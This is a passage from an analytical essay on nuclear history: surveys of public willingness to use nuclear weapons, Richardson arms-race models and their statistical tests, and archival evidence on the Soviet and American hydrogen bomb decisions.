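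Another version of the experiment added a deal to end the war, under which Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, could stay on as a spiritual figure without political power and with immunity from prosecution. Sagan and Valentino modelled this on the terms that let Japan keep its emperor. With the deal as a third choice, 41.1 percent of respondents took it, and support for killing 100,000 people with a nuclear bomb fell by 15 points to 40.3 percent. These respondents still preferred the bomb when it was not needed to win the war or save American soldiers' lives. Some of them clearly wanted revenge. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), a large majority of those who favoured a nuclear attack said that the Iranian people bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government.

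These answers support an American diplomat's 1948 prediction that voters might press a reluctant president to use the bomb to save American soldiers. If the public of 1950 was at all like that of 2015, Truman had little public support for not using the bomb in Korea.

### What changes people's minds

In the autumn of 2024, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues presented the Iranian scenario to 2,957 American adults and varied the number of soldiers at risk (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 2026). When the scenario mentioned political tension at home but no military deaths, about one in seven people chose a nuclear strike, whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. When 40,000 soldiers would otherwise die, 50 percent chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 35.9 percent chose one that would kill 2 million. More than 20 percent chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers.

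People reacted to proportions as much as to totals. Saving 8,000 soldiers won more support when it cut the expected losses from 8,000 to zero than when it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000. Several respondents said that trading 100,000 Iranian lives for 40,000 American lives seemed fair, but that 2 million Iranian lives was too many.

The most worrying result in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* is that adding a smaller nuclear strike to the options can increase support for nuclear use. After people had answered once, the researchers offered them both strikes alongside the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, support for using some nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, and nearly all of it went to the smaller bomb. These supporters included 169 people who had rejected nuclear weapons the first time, one of whom said it was "kind of like a bargain".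 For people who had started with the smaller strike, adding the larger one left total support almost unchanged, at about 32 percent. Staff officers usually give a president several options at once, so the result could matter outside a survey, though nobody has shown that presidents respond in this way.

Slovic and his co-workers also examined who supports nuclear strikes. Republicans chose the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (43.5 against 20.6 percent), but among the people with the most punitive attitudes the parties were level at 47 percent. The researchers infer that a wish to punish matters more than party. Their measure of punitiveness weakens this inference because it includes opinions on gun control, abortion, the southern border and Confederate monuments, which are close to being measures of party. A sturdier finding is that women supported nuclear strikes more than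 men did at every stated level of military deaths, but less than men when the story left those deaths out, which suggests that women cared more about protecting the soldiers.

In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), Sagan and Valentino gave people messages for and against a nuclear strike together, as in a public debate. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an article from CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford, counter-arguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. Legal and moral objections had little effect. But the warning that American use might encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies lowered support for a strike significantly, even after people had read the reply to it.

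This fits the idea of a tradition of non-use better than that of a moral taboo, since people were worried about how a precedent would harm them. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) argue that such experiments rest on poor theory, partly because they set calculation against norms as if people had to follow one or the other. The precedent argument supports this criticism, because breaking a precedent is harmful only if other governments have been treating non-use as a rule.

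### Signs of a stronger aversion

Some surveys have found much more reluctance. In Germany, which has no nuclear weapons but hosts American ones, researchers asked the public and members of the political elite about four scenarios for using them. Political Violence at a Glance's *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons* reports that the vast majority opposed nuclear use in all four, even in response to a Russian nuclear strike, and that the elite was more reluctant than the public. But in 2022, Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill published surveys from the United States, Britain, France and Israel that found considerable support for nuclear strikes in all four countries. Americans are therefore not unusual among citizens of nuclear-armed democracies. The German result may have as much to do with Germany's vulnerability as with its memory of war, since a nuclear exchange with Russia could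 destroy Germany, while Iran, the target in the American scenario, cannot retaliate.

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts found signs of reluctance to use nuclear weapons among Americans with military training. The lab surveyed 750 veterans and serving personnel between 9 and 23 June 2025, while Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 21 percent said nuclear weapons should never be used, 47 percent would allow them only in "limited and extreme circumstances", and 32 percent wanted the president to keep sole authority to launch them. Support for sole authority fell by ten points over the two weeks. The lab's director, Charli Carpenter, thinks the taboo against using nuclear weapons may be getting stronger. Support for limits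 on the president's authority had risen in every category since the lab's similar survey the previous summer, *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024).

Carpenter's reading goes further than these answers support. The question combines who should decide on nuclear use with when the weapons may be used, so people who distrusted the president in office that June could have moved away from sole authority without becoming more averse to the bomb. Someone who accepts nuclear use in extreme circumstances might also well count the deaths of 20,000 soldiers as such a circumstance. Her best evidence is another question, in which people imagined being ordered to take part in a nuclear attack on a city. Only 44 percent said they would comply, and 42 percent said they would refuse, a grave step for anyone in uniform. But they were not told that the attack would save their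 comrades.

### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions researchers ask. Respondents asked only whether nuclear weapons should ever be used have no reason to say yes. Those asked to choose between a nuclear strike and the deaths of 20,000 soldiers must accept one terrible outcome or the other. The Khamenei deal shows how far support for a strike falls when respondents have a third option.

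People are also more likely to approve of a nuclear strike than to prefer one. In the Iranian scenario, 47.7 percent would have chosen to kill 2 million people, but 59 percent would have backed a president who did. Some people evidently defer to the president or rally to him in wartime. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022) describes an experiment by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells in which support was also higher when the president made the decision. Support was lower when people read vivid descriptions of what the bomb does, or when the enemy might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Iranian scenario mentions neither, so it probably shows public support near its highest.

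These figures don't establish a trend. In 2015, 55.6 percent of respondents would have killed 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 soldiers, and in 2024 only 50 percent would have done so to save 40,000. But Slovic and his co-workers recruited paid volunteers online, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and about 85 percent of them had been to college. With some 200 people in each group, a difference of five or six points could also be due to chance.

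Surveys might misjudge wartime opinion in either direction. Sagan and Valentino call theirs a conservative test, because no news story can recreate the anger and urgency of 1945. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that such scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. Choosing to destroy Mashhad in a survey kills nobody, and in a real crisis respondents might hear bishops, generals and allied governments argue against it.

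### From the public to leaders, and back to Hiroshima

The people who would decide on a nuclear strike seem to be more cautious than the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran the same experiment on the American public and on American military officers and strategists, and found the officers and strategists significantly more reluctant. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, also found a substantial gap between British members of parliament and citizens.

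Leaders do pay attention to voters, however. *Atomic Responsiveness* describes an experiment in which British members of parliament and British and American officials were told that varying shares of the public supported a strike. High support made participants notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none, but had less effect on their willingness to retaliate for a nuclear attack. Weak public aversion could therefore reduce leaders' restraint, even if officials start out more reluctant than the public. But the participants were answering a questionnaire, and they might respond differently in a crisis meeting during a war that was going badly.

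The experiments can't show whether Hiroshima discouraged later use, because they measure how strong the aversion is now, not where it came from. To learn its origin, researchers would need a comparison group of people who had never heard of Hiroshima, and no such group exists. The closest substitute is Logan's finding that members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about them, were less willing to use them. But nobody assigned that knowledge at random, and people who read about nuclear weapons may have disliked them to begin with. Researchers could remind half their respondents of Hiroshima and see whether their answers changed, but that would only measure the effect of a reminder on people who already know about the bombing.

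Most Americans approved of the bombing in 1945, but they had seen little of what it did to people on the ground. If the experiment by Koch and Wells is a guide, pictures and survivors' accounts would have lowered their approval, so public aversion may have grown slowly as the details came out. If the bomb had only been tested in a desert, the public would have had no such details to learn, though it might still have feared retaliation and a bad precedent, the two practical worries that lower support in today's experiments.

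## Mathematical models of the arms race and how well they fit

Nuclear arsenals grew enormously after the American monopoly ended, and their size affects the expected toll of nuclear war. If American first possession made them bigger or smaller, it affected the danger for decades. Since the First World War, researchers have used equations to study what makes arsenals grow.

### Richardson's equations

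Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who made his name in the mathematics of weather. He began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, according to Smith (2020) in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. Richardson cited Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, who believed that when one side armed, it forced the other to arm, and that this led to war. Richardson's model became widely known through his book *Arms and Insecurity*, published in 1960, seven years after his death.

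In the model, country A has x arms and country B has y. Two equations give the speed at which each stock changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Three terms determine how fast A builds:

- **Reaction (ky).** The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and k measures how strongly A responds.
- **Fatigue (−ax).** The more arms A already has, the more their cost slows further building.
- **Grievance (g).** A's standing hostility or ambition makes it build even if B has no arms.

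The letters l, b and h are the corresponding terms for B. This is an action-reaction model, in which each side builds arms mainly in response to the other's. Richardson called it a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Nikolaidou and Smith add in *Arms race models and econometric applications* that no country is at fault in such a race once the process has started.

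The stocks stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. Solving the two equations then gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

The two countries reach this balance only if ab is greater than kl. To see why, suppose B adds one weapon. A responds until its extra fatigue cancels its extra reaction, which happens when it has added k/a weapons. B then adds l/b weapons for each of those, or kl/ab in total. Each round of B's building is therefore kl/ab times the size of the last, so the race dies down if that fraction is below one and never stops if it is above one.

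If a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 10, with time measured in years, then ab is 0.25, kl is 0.09, and each country settles at (5 + 3)/0.16 = 50 weapons. If both countries react twice as strongly, so that k = l = 0.6, then kl is 0.36, which is more than ab. The formula then gives an impossible −100 weapons each, and the race never levels off. Starting from zero, each country has about 170 weapons after ten years and 640 after twenty.

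### What a head start changes

Suppose country A begins with 100 weapons and country B with none. In the stable case, A has 72 and B has 28 after one year, and after four years they have 52 and 48. If B had started with the 100 instead, the figures would be reversed, but both countries would still end at 50. First possession therefore affects how many weapons each country has along the way, but not how many it ends up with. It could still matter a great deal while the gap lasts, which was Churchill's concern.

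In the unstable case, A's lead also disappears, but it leaves both arsenals larger. After ten years each country has about 308 weapons, compared with 172 if both had started from nothing. A's head start has the same lasting effect as starting the whole race four years earlier, which resembles Belfield's complaint that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward.

With equal coefficients, these totals are the same whichever country starts ahead. If one country reacts more strongly, the race grows faster when its rival starts ahead. It is hard to say which country would have reacted more strongly in 1945, since Stalin reacted quickly to Hiroshima and Truman reacted quickly to the first Soviet test.

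All these results rest on the doubtful assumption that the coefficients stay the same whoever gets the bomb and however they use it. If the destruction of Hiroshima made Stalin permanently more hostile or fearful, the grievance term h went up. Doubling h to 20 in the stable example enlarges both arsenals, to about 69 weapons for A and 81 for B. The character of the first possessor could also affect h, since a country its rival trusts more would cause a smaller rise in grievance.

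The reassuring result for the stable case also depends on the model's simplicity. Smith points out that three countries can have an unstable race even if every pair of them would be stable alone. With the numbers above, a country that reacts at 0.3 to each of two rivals reacts at 0.6 in all, more than its fatigue of 0.5. He also cites work by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator on weapons that become more effective per unit as a country acquires more of them. A race with such weapons can have several resting points, some high and some low, so the starting position can determine where it ends.

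*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay in decisions to a more elaborate version of the model. This is realistic, since nuclear forces take years to plan and build. Once the delay passes a critical length, the peaceful balance becomes unstable. One possible result is a "chronic arms race", which continues indefinitely in the background of ordinary life.

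### Two dilemmas

Richardson's countries never choose anything. As the political scientist Fearon notes, they react automatically, and after the Second World War many theorists turned to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each country decides whether to arm. A related idea is the security dilemma, a situation in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This table gives illustrative values to the four possible outcomes for country A:

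| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Security dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Only A arms | 4 | 3 |
| Neither arms | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| Only B arms | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma model of the arms race, two countries each choose whether to arm, and each would most like to be the only one armed. Each scores one point more by arming, whatever the other does. Both therefore arm and score 2 points, although both would have scored 3 if neither had armed. Promising not to arm doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

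They can do better if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each country holds back until the other cheats, then arms for good, and values each year at a fraction d of the year before. Holding back is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Cheating is worth 4 this year and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when d is one half or more. This strategy works only if each country can see what the other is building, and the Soviet Union of the 1940s was very good at keeping secrets.

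In the security dilemma, each country likes mutual restraint best and arms only because it fears that the other will. If country A thinks there is a probability p that country B will hold back, its expected payoff is 1 + 3p from holding back and 2 + p from arming. Holding back is better if p is above one half, so inspections and other reassurance could prevent the race by raising p. They would not prevent it in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each country would want to arm even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

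Whichever table describes Stalin, his best choice once the United States had the bomb was to build one too. In both tables, arming against a rival that is armed and will stay armed gives a payoff of 2, and holding back gives 1. The Americans would have faced the same choice under a Soviet monopoly. Before either country had the bomb, mutual restraint was possible if their motives were those of the security dilemma. Afterwards, it would have required the country with the bomb to give it up, and the 1946 talks broke down over this.

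### Building for reasons at home

Some scholars doubt that countries build weapons mainly in response to a rival. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who thought the action-reaction scheme "highly dubious, if not completely false" and explained arming by each country's own armaments policy. Arms manufacturers want orders, the armed services compete for money, and scientists like to see their designs built. Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, blamed "a sort of technological exuberance".

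Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, apply a similar argument to the Soviet Union. Their institute supports modernising American nuclear forces, and they want to refute the claim that American programmes cause arms races. They cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the Soviets responded to improvements in the quality of American weapons, but that the number of Soviet weapons depended more on the defence industry's need for steady production. They also quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

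Richardson's equations can represent this view if k and l are zero. In the example with a = 0.5 and g = 10, each country then settles at 20 weapons whatever the other has. Domestic interests can also produce runaway growth. If every new factory creates jobs and lobbyists, a larger arsenal may lead to more building, which makes the fatigue coefficient a negative. If a is −0.1, an arsenal would grow by at least 10 percent a year even without a rival.

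If this explains most of the Soviet build-up, American restraint in the 1960s would have done little to limit it. The American bomb would also have contributed less to the eventual size of the Soviet arsenal. The bomb would still have affected when the growth began, because the Soviet Union had to build a bomb industry before that industry could press for more orders.

### Tests on American and Soviet data

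Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. The spending grew exponentially, which he took as support. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, says the same figures disconfirm the model. Smith raises the wider difficulty that domestic pressure, or a common response to some third country, could produce the same exponential growth.

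Later researchers mostly used regression, a statistical method for estimating how much one quantity changes with others. They tried to predict a country's arms in one year from its own arms the year before and its rival's arms in an earlier year. If including the rival's arms improved the prediction by more than chance would explain, they took that as evidence that the country was reacting to its rival.

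Most such studies of the United States and the Soviet Union found little or no reaction, according to Aboughoushe's 1992 thesis, *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*. Domestic forces seemed to explain most of what both countries acquired. Smith also finds limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations in arms races generally. India and Pakistan looked like a better case because their spending showed a fairly steady reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons.

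Whether a model finds an arms race can depend on what it measures. Ward (1984), in *Differential Paths to Parity*, modelled American and Soviet military spending and weapons stocks from 1952 to 1978. The budgets alone showed no race, since Soviet spending kept rising whatever the Americans did. When Ward compared weapons stocks, the Soviet Union appeared to be racing to catch up.

*Policy Components of Arms Competitions* (McCubbins, 1983) found evidence of competition between pairs of weapons systems with opposing purposes. Aboughoushe also divided the race into parts and counted nuclear warheads. He found that the two countries reacted to each other over warheads on submarines from 1972 to 1987 and, strongly though unequally, over warheads on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) from 1960 to 1971. But he found no reaction in the total number of strategic warheads from 1967 to 1984.

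Total military budgets are a poor measure of a nuclear arms race. Trachtenberg and colleagues put nuclear forces at a little over 17 percent of the American defence budget in the early 1960s and nearly 11 percent in the 1980s. The rest paid for other things, including the war in Vietnam. Soviet budgets were secret, so researchers relied on American estimates. After the CIA revised its estimates in the 1970s, RAND's *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977) re-estimated a model of American, Soviet and Chinese spending in two ways, but neither gave results that could help the United States choose a strategy.

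A government may respond to its rival over several years, or to what it expects its rival to have later. Rattinger also suggests that countries might answer a rival's increases but ignore its cuts, which would fit Brown's remark. The standard equations do not allow for any of this, so they can miss a real reaction.

Regression may also exaggerate how much a country's arms spending depends on its own past spending. Suppose that, apart from random shocks, a country keeps half of any change in its spending from one year to the next, and that half of each shock also carries over. A standard regression would give an estimate of (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, instead of the true 0.5, according to a formula that Rattinger gives for the simplest case. The error shrinks when the equation includes outside influences.

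These faults help to explain why many tests found no reaction, but they don't prove that there was one. The positive findings rest on little data, because arms races are short. Aboughoushe's ICBM test covers only 12 years. Rattinger warns that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a model could account for even 98 percent of the variation by chance. Researchers can also try different weapons, periods and delays until they find the answer they expected.

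None of these tests on American and Soviet data covers the American monopoly. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to count before August 1949, and even Ward's long series starts three years later. The evidence that the American bomb hastened the Soviet one comes from the history of Stalin's project rather than from regressions.

### The warhead totals

The American stockpile grew quickly after the monopoly ended, reaching 25,540 warheads by 1962, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Military Has 3,822 Nuclear Weapons*, and it kept growing until 1967. The Soviet Union then had fewer than 10,000, according to TIME. The American total fell to between 24,000 and 28,000 in the 1970s and to around 23,000 in the 1980s, while the Soviet total passed it and kept growing until 1986.

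These figures are hard to explain as a response by each side to the other's warheads. The Americans built most of their stockpile while the Soviet one was small. They may have been responding to the Red Army, or to the bombers and missiles they expected the Soviets to build. If so, the equation should use those forces instead of the count of Soviet warheads.

The later years do not fit the unstable case with fixed coefficients either, since a growing Soviet arsenal should eventually have made the American one grow again. Nor do they fit a stable race with equal coefficients, in which the country that starts behind never overtakes the other. A stable race in which the Soviets had more grievance or less fatigue would produce both the American decline and the Soviet lead, but the same pattern would appear if the two countries followed their own plans and started at different times. The National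 Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the Soviet Union six to ten years behind in numbers during the build-up, which fits either explanation.

The totals are also a rough measure of strength because they count a short-range battlefield weapon the same as a warhead that can destroy a city on another continent. The Soviet figures are estimates, and Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* warns that those for shorter-range weapons are very uncertain.

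### Wohlstetter's objection

By the late 1960s the action-reaction model had influential supporters in Washington. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said in 1967 that a build-up on either side "necessarily" triggered a reaction on the other. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon official, argued that the reactions were often premature or exaggerated. If they were right, American planners who assumed the worst about Soviet intentions were helping to cause the build-up they feared.

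Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in 1958 that deterrence was delicate, attacked this account in two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He compared past American forecasts with what the Soviets had built and found that the forecasts had tended to be too low. He also showed that the number of American strategic weapons had declined, and concluded that the two countries were rivals but not in a race.

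The size of forecasting errors matters a good deal in Richardson's model. In the stable example, both countries settle at 50 weapons. If A always believes that B has twice as many weapons as it does, k in effect doubles to 0.6, and A settles at about 157 weapons and B at 114. If both make the same mistake, the race becomes the unstable one above. If A instead sees only half of B's weapons, A settles at about 32 and B at 39. If Wohlstetter was right that American forecasts were too low, the errors should have restrained the race. That would undermine Rathjens's claim about exaggerated reactions, but a government that underestimates its rival can still be reacting to it.

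Paul C. Warnke, who later headed the American arms control agency, replied in "Apes on a Treadmill" (1975) that both countries kept piling up weapons in quantities that made no military sense. The Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) continued the argument. Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, wrote that Wohlstetter wanted policy to rest on facts and favoured reducing both arsenals to equal, lower totals. Warnke's grandson, Paul S. Warnke, replied that Wohlstetter had chosen the measures that suited his argument. He wrote that the Johnson and Nixon administrations had regularly overestimated Soviet progress with multiple warheads and missile accuracy, and that the United States was well ahead in total warheads on ballistic missiles.

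Soviet evidence supports the Warnkes on the quality of the missiles. In the 1970s, American analysts feared a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, when accurate Soviet ICBMs could destroy American missiles in their silos and the United States would not yet have its own new missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the Americans seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force and that the window never existed.

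Wohlstetter could still be right that earlier forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low. Together, the errors would have slowed the American build-up in the 1960s and sped it up in the 1970s. A model with one reaction coefficient for the whole Cold War would miss both effects.

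## Which side drove the arms race: the declassified record

Warhead counts fit several explanations of the arms race about equally well. The decisions behind them are better evidence because they help show who acted first, what each government knew, and whether the other side would have acted anyway. Historians can judge these questions much better now than during the Cold War because Russia declassified many of its early nuclear records in the 1990s.

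### Stalin's order of August 1945

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned a small laboratory project into a crash programme. The decree created a nine-member committee, including two scientists, and a directorate to run the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist leading the work, to do it "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Kurchatov at first promised a bomb in 1947. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

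The Americans clearly moved first. The claim that Stalin would have built the bomb anyway could mean either that no American diplomacy could have talked him out of it once the United States had the bomb, or that he would have made the same effort if there had been no American bomb.

The historians mostly agree that diplomacy would not have kept Stalin from seeking a bomb. David Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Stalin would have wanted his own even if Truman had spoken to him frankly about the American bomb before using it. He thinks frankness might have left less bitterness. Craig and Radchenko also hold that Stalin would have stopped at nothing, but they think he was sure the Americans meant to use the bomb against Russia, whereas Holloway thinks he expected political pressure and no early attack. If Holloway is right, even a convincing American promise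 never to attack would have done little to dissuade him, because he would still have wanted to be free of the pressure.

There is much less reason to think Stalin would have made the same effort without an American bomb, because the Soviet project stayed small throughout the war with Germany.

It is harder to say whether Stalin sped up his project because of the destruction of Hiroshima or only because the Americans had a working bomb. Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July that the United States had a weapon of unusual power, and three Soviet participants later wrote that Stalin responded by talking of speeding up his own project. If they remembered correctly, he had decided to hurry before any city was bombed. He issued no such order before Hiroshima, but he had only about two weeks to do so. Holloway puts more weight on Hiroshima because the bomb proved more destructive than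 Soviet intelligence had predicted. One intelligence report had put the yield of the coming American test at 5 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), about a quarter of the true figure.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In response to the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Edward Teller and several other scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. American physicists had studied it since 1942 without giving it much priority, and Truman had not heard of it until October 1949, according to Correll (2015). Its advocates argued that the Soviets would eventually get it, and that without it the United States would be a second-class power at best.

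The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, what to do. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October and agreed that an all-out effort to build the Super would be wrong. Herbert York, the former weapons-laboratory director, printed long extracts from their declassified report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). The committee wanted more uranium and plutonium, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and work on "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. It also judged that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" of the Super had a better than even chance of success within five years.

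The committee objected mainly that the Super's power had no limit. Anyone who used it would be deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and the fallout from a few very large bombs might affect the whole world. In an addendum written by James Conant, six members said that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They hoped the United States could limit war by its example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote separately, wanted Truman to condemn the weapon publicly and invite other nations to pledge not to build it. They thought the Americans could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

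Both groups thought the Soviets might build a Super regardless. They argued that an American Super would not deter them, and that the United States could answer a Soviet one with its large stock of atomic bombs.

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how often these men changed their minds about the weapon. Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended work on the Super during the war, turned against it on moral grounds in late 1945, and were supporting research on it again by 1947. Fermi also concluded, reluctantly, that the United States would have to build it if the Soviets did.

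Truman rejected the committee's advice on 31 January 1950. Four days earlier Klaus Fuchs had signed a confession to spying for the Soviet Union, and six weeks later Truman ordered an all-out programme. Nobody yet had a hydrogen bomb design that worked, as Hirsch and Mathews (1990) showed in *The H-Bomb* from a secret history that Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. But many Americans believed at the time that Fuchs had given away the secret of the bomb.

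Teller's design needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, to start the reaction. Within months of Truman's decision, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and an assistant calculated that the design would need enormous amounts of tritium. For each kilogram of it they made, the reactors would produce about 70 fewer kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Teller found the two-stage design only in early 1951. Bethe thought someone could have done the discouraging calculations before Truman decided.

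### What the Soviets were doing meanwhile

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began before Truman's decision, but the Americans had unintentionally prompted it. According to *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, which the Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov based on Russian archives, spies reported on the Super from 1945, and a small team of Soviet theorists began to study it in 1946. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of Teller's design. Stalin, Molotov and Beria had a translation within weeks and took it as evidence that the Americans might be close to a major advance, although the American project was making slow progress on a design that would not work. By 10 June they had responded by making hydrogen bomb research official policy.

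One result was a new theoretical group that included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov. That autumn he proposed the Layer Cake, in which alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel surround an atomic bomb. It was much more powerful than an ordinary atomic bomb, but its yield, unlike that of a two-stage bomb, could not be increased without limit. The design Fuchs passed on did mislead the Soviets, who pursued their own version of it until the end of 1953, but his warning also led them to set up the group that produced their first thermonuclear weapon. Hirsch and Mathews therefore go too far in calling what he knew about the hydrogen bomb worse than worthless.

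In June 1949 Soviet physicists recommended further work on both hydrogen bomb designs. Beria made no new decision for more than seven months. Holloway explains that Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test, though that was over by the end of August. Truman's announcement prompted him to act. The committee in charge of the Soviet programme discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered its construction. According to Holloway, Beria's covering letter to Stalin argued that the Soviet Union needed this expensive weapon because its enemy was going to have it.

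The two countries then tested as follows:

| Test | Date | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy Mike (American, two-stage, far too bulky for a bomber) | 1 November 1952 | 10 megatons |
| Layer Cake (Soviet, single-stage) | 12 August 1953 | about 400 kilotons |
| Bravo (American, two-stage, easily adapted for aircraft) | 1 March 1954 | 15 megatons |
| First Soviet two-stage bomb | 22 November 1955 | 1.6 megatons |

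*Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) puts the gap between comparable American and Soviet tests at three years. Some people put the Soviets only about ten months behind by counting from the American Mike test to the Soviet Layer Cake, but according to the article these were different kinds of weapon.

### York's alternative worlds

York used this chronology to ask what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In both of his main scenarios, the Soviets still test the Layer Cake in August 1953, while the United States improves its atomic bombs but does not try to build a "superbomb", his word for the two-stage weapon.

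The Layer Cake would not have given the Soviets an advantage, because the Americans had King, an atomic bomb without fusion fuel. They tested it in November 1952, and it yielded 500 kilotons, slightly more than the Layer Cake. They might have tested it earlier if they had not been waiting for the complicated Mike device.

The American government would have detected the Soviet test of August 1953 and started a crash programme of its own. The actual American programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test, and the same interval after August 1953 would have ended in the spring of 1956. York thought the Americans would probably have been quicker, because they would have had better computers, three more years of theory and the results of a boosting test planned before the first Soviet atomic explosion. He estimated that the first American superbomb would have come between September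 1955 and April 1956.

| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| Actual history | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In York's worst plausible world, the Soviets might test a superbomb first, by up to five months. He thought this would hardly matter, since a country usually needs years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the Americans could produce them faster. In his most probable world, the Soviets come second because there is no American superbomb test to spur them on until 1955 or 1956.

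He also considered a better outcome, in which the idea for the superbomb comes so late that Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev are both in power and agree on limits. He gave this much less than an even chance but thought it worth a small risk.

York wrote long before the Russian archives opened, and they contradict him on one point. He believed that Mike had shown the Soviets that there was a far better kind of bomb, and that its fallout might have helped them work out the design. But Soviet officials never learned how powerful Mike was and were not even sure it was a thermonuclear test. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that Beria told his scientists in December 1952 to make every effort, but they put that effort into the Layer Cake.

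The spur York had in mind came 16 months later, from the Bravo test. By then the Soviets had given up on Teller's original design and were considering two stages, but they doubted their scheme would work. Bravo's size convinced them that the Americans had found a way to do it. In March and April 1954 the Soviets had the crucial idea of using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel.

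It is less clear whether fallout gave Soviet scientists the idea. Bethe believed that debris from Mike could have revealed it, and Hirsch and Mathews found that British scientists did learn the principle from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Holloway's later evidence suggests that Soviet scientists did not learn it this way. Soviet aircraft collected debris from the 1954 tests, but shortly before the test of November 1955, Kurchatov and his colleagues wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had used the same principle and only inferred it from the size of the explosions. They could hardly have written this if they had found the principle in American fallout.

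York's argument still holds after the correction, because his alternative worlds have no Bravo test in 1954 either. The Soviets needed about 20 months to get from the crucial idea to a test. To test in November 1955 without Bravo, they would have needed the idea by the spring of 1954, within months of abandoning their old design. That is possible, because one of their physicists had been pressing for a two-stage design since 1952. To test in 1957 or 1958, they would have needed the idea between about May 1955 and April 1957. York's preferred dates are reasonable, but they depend on a guess about when Soviet physicists would have had the idea.

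In another respect he was too cautious, because he assumed that the Soviets would have tested the Layer Cake on the same date whatever Truman did. They ordered its construction in response to Truman's announcement, and might well have started later if Truman had said nothing.

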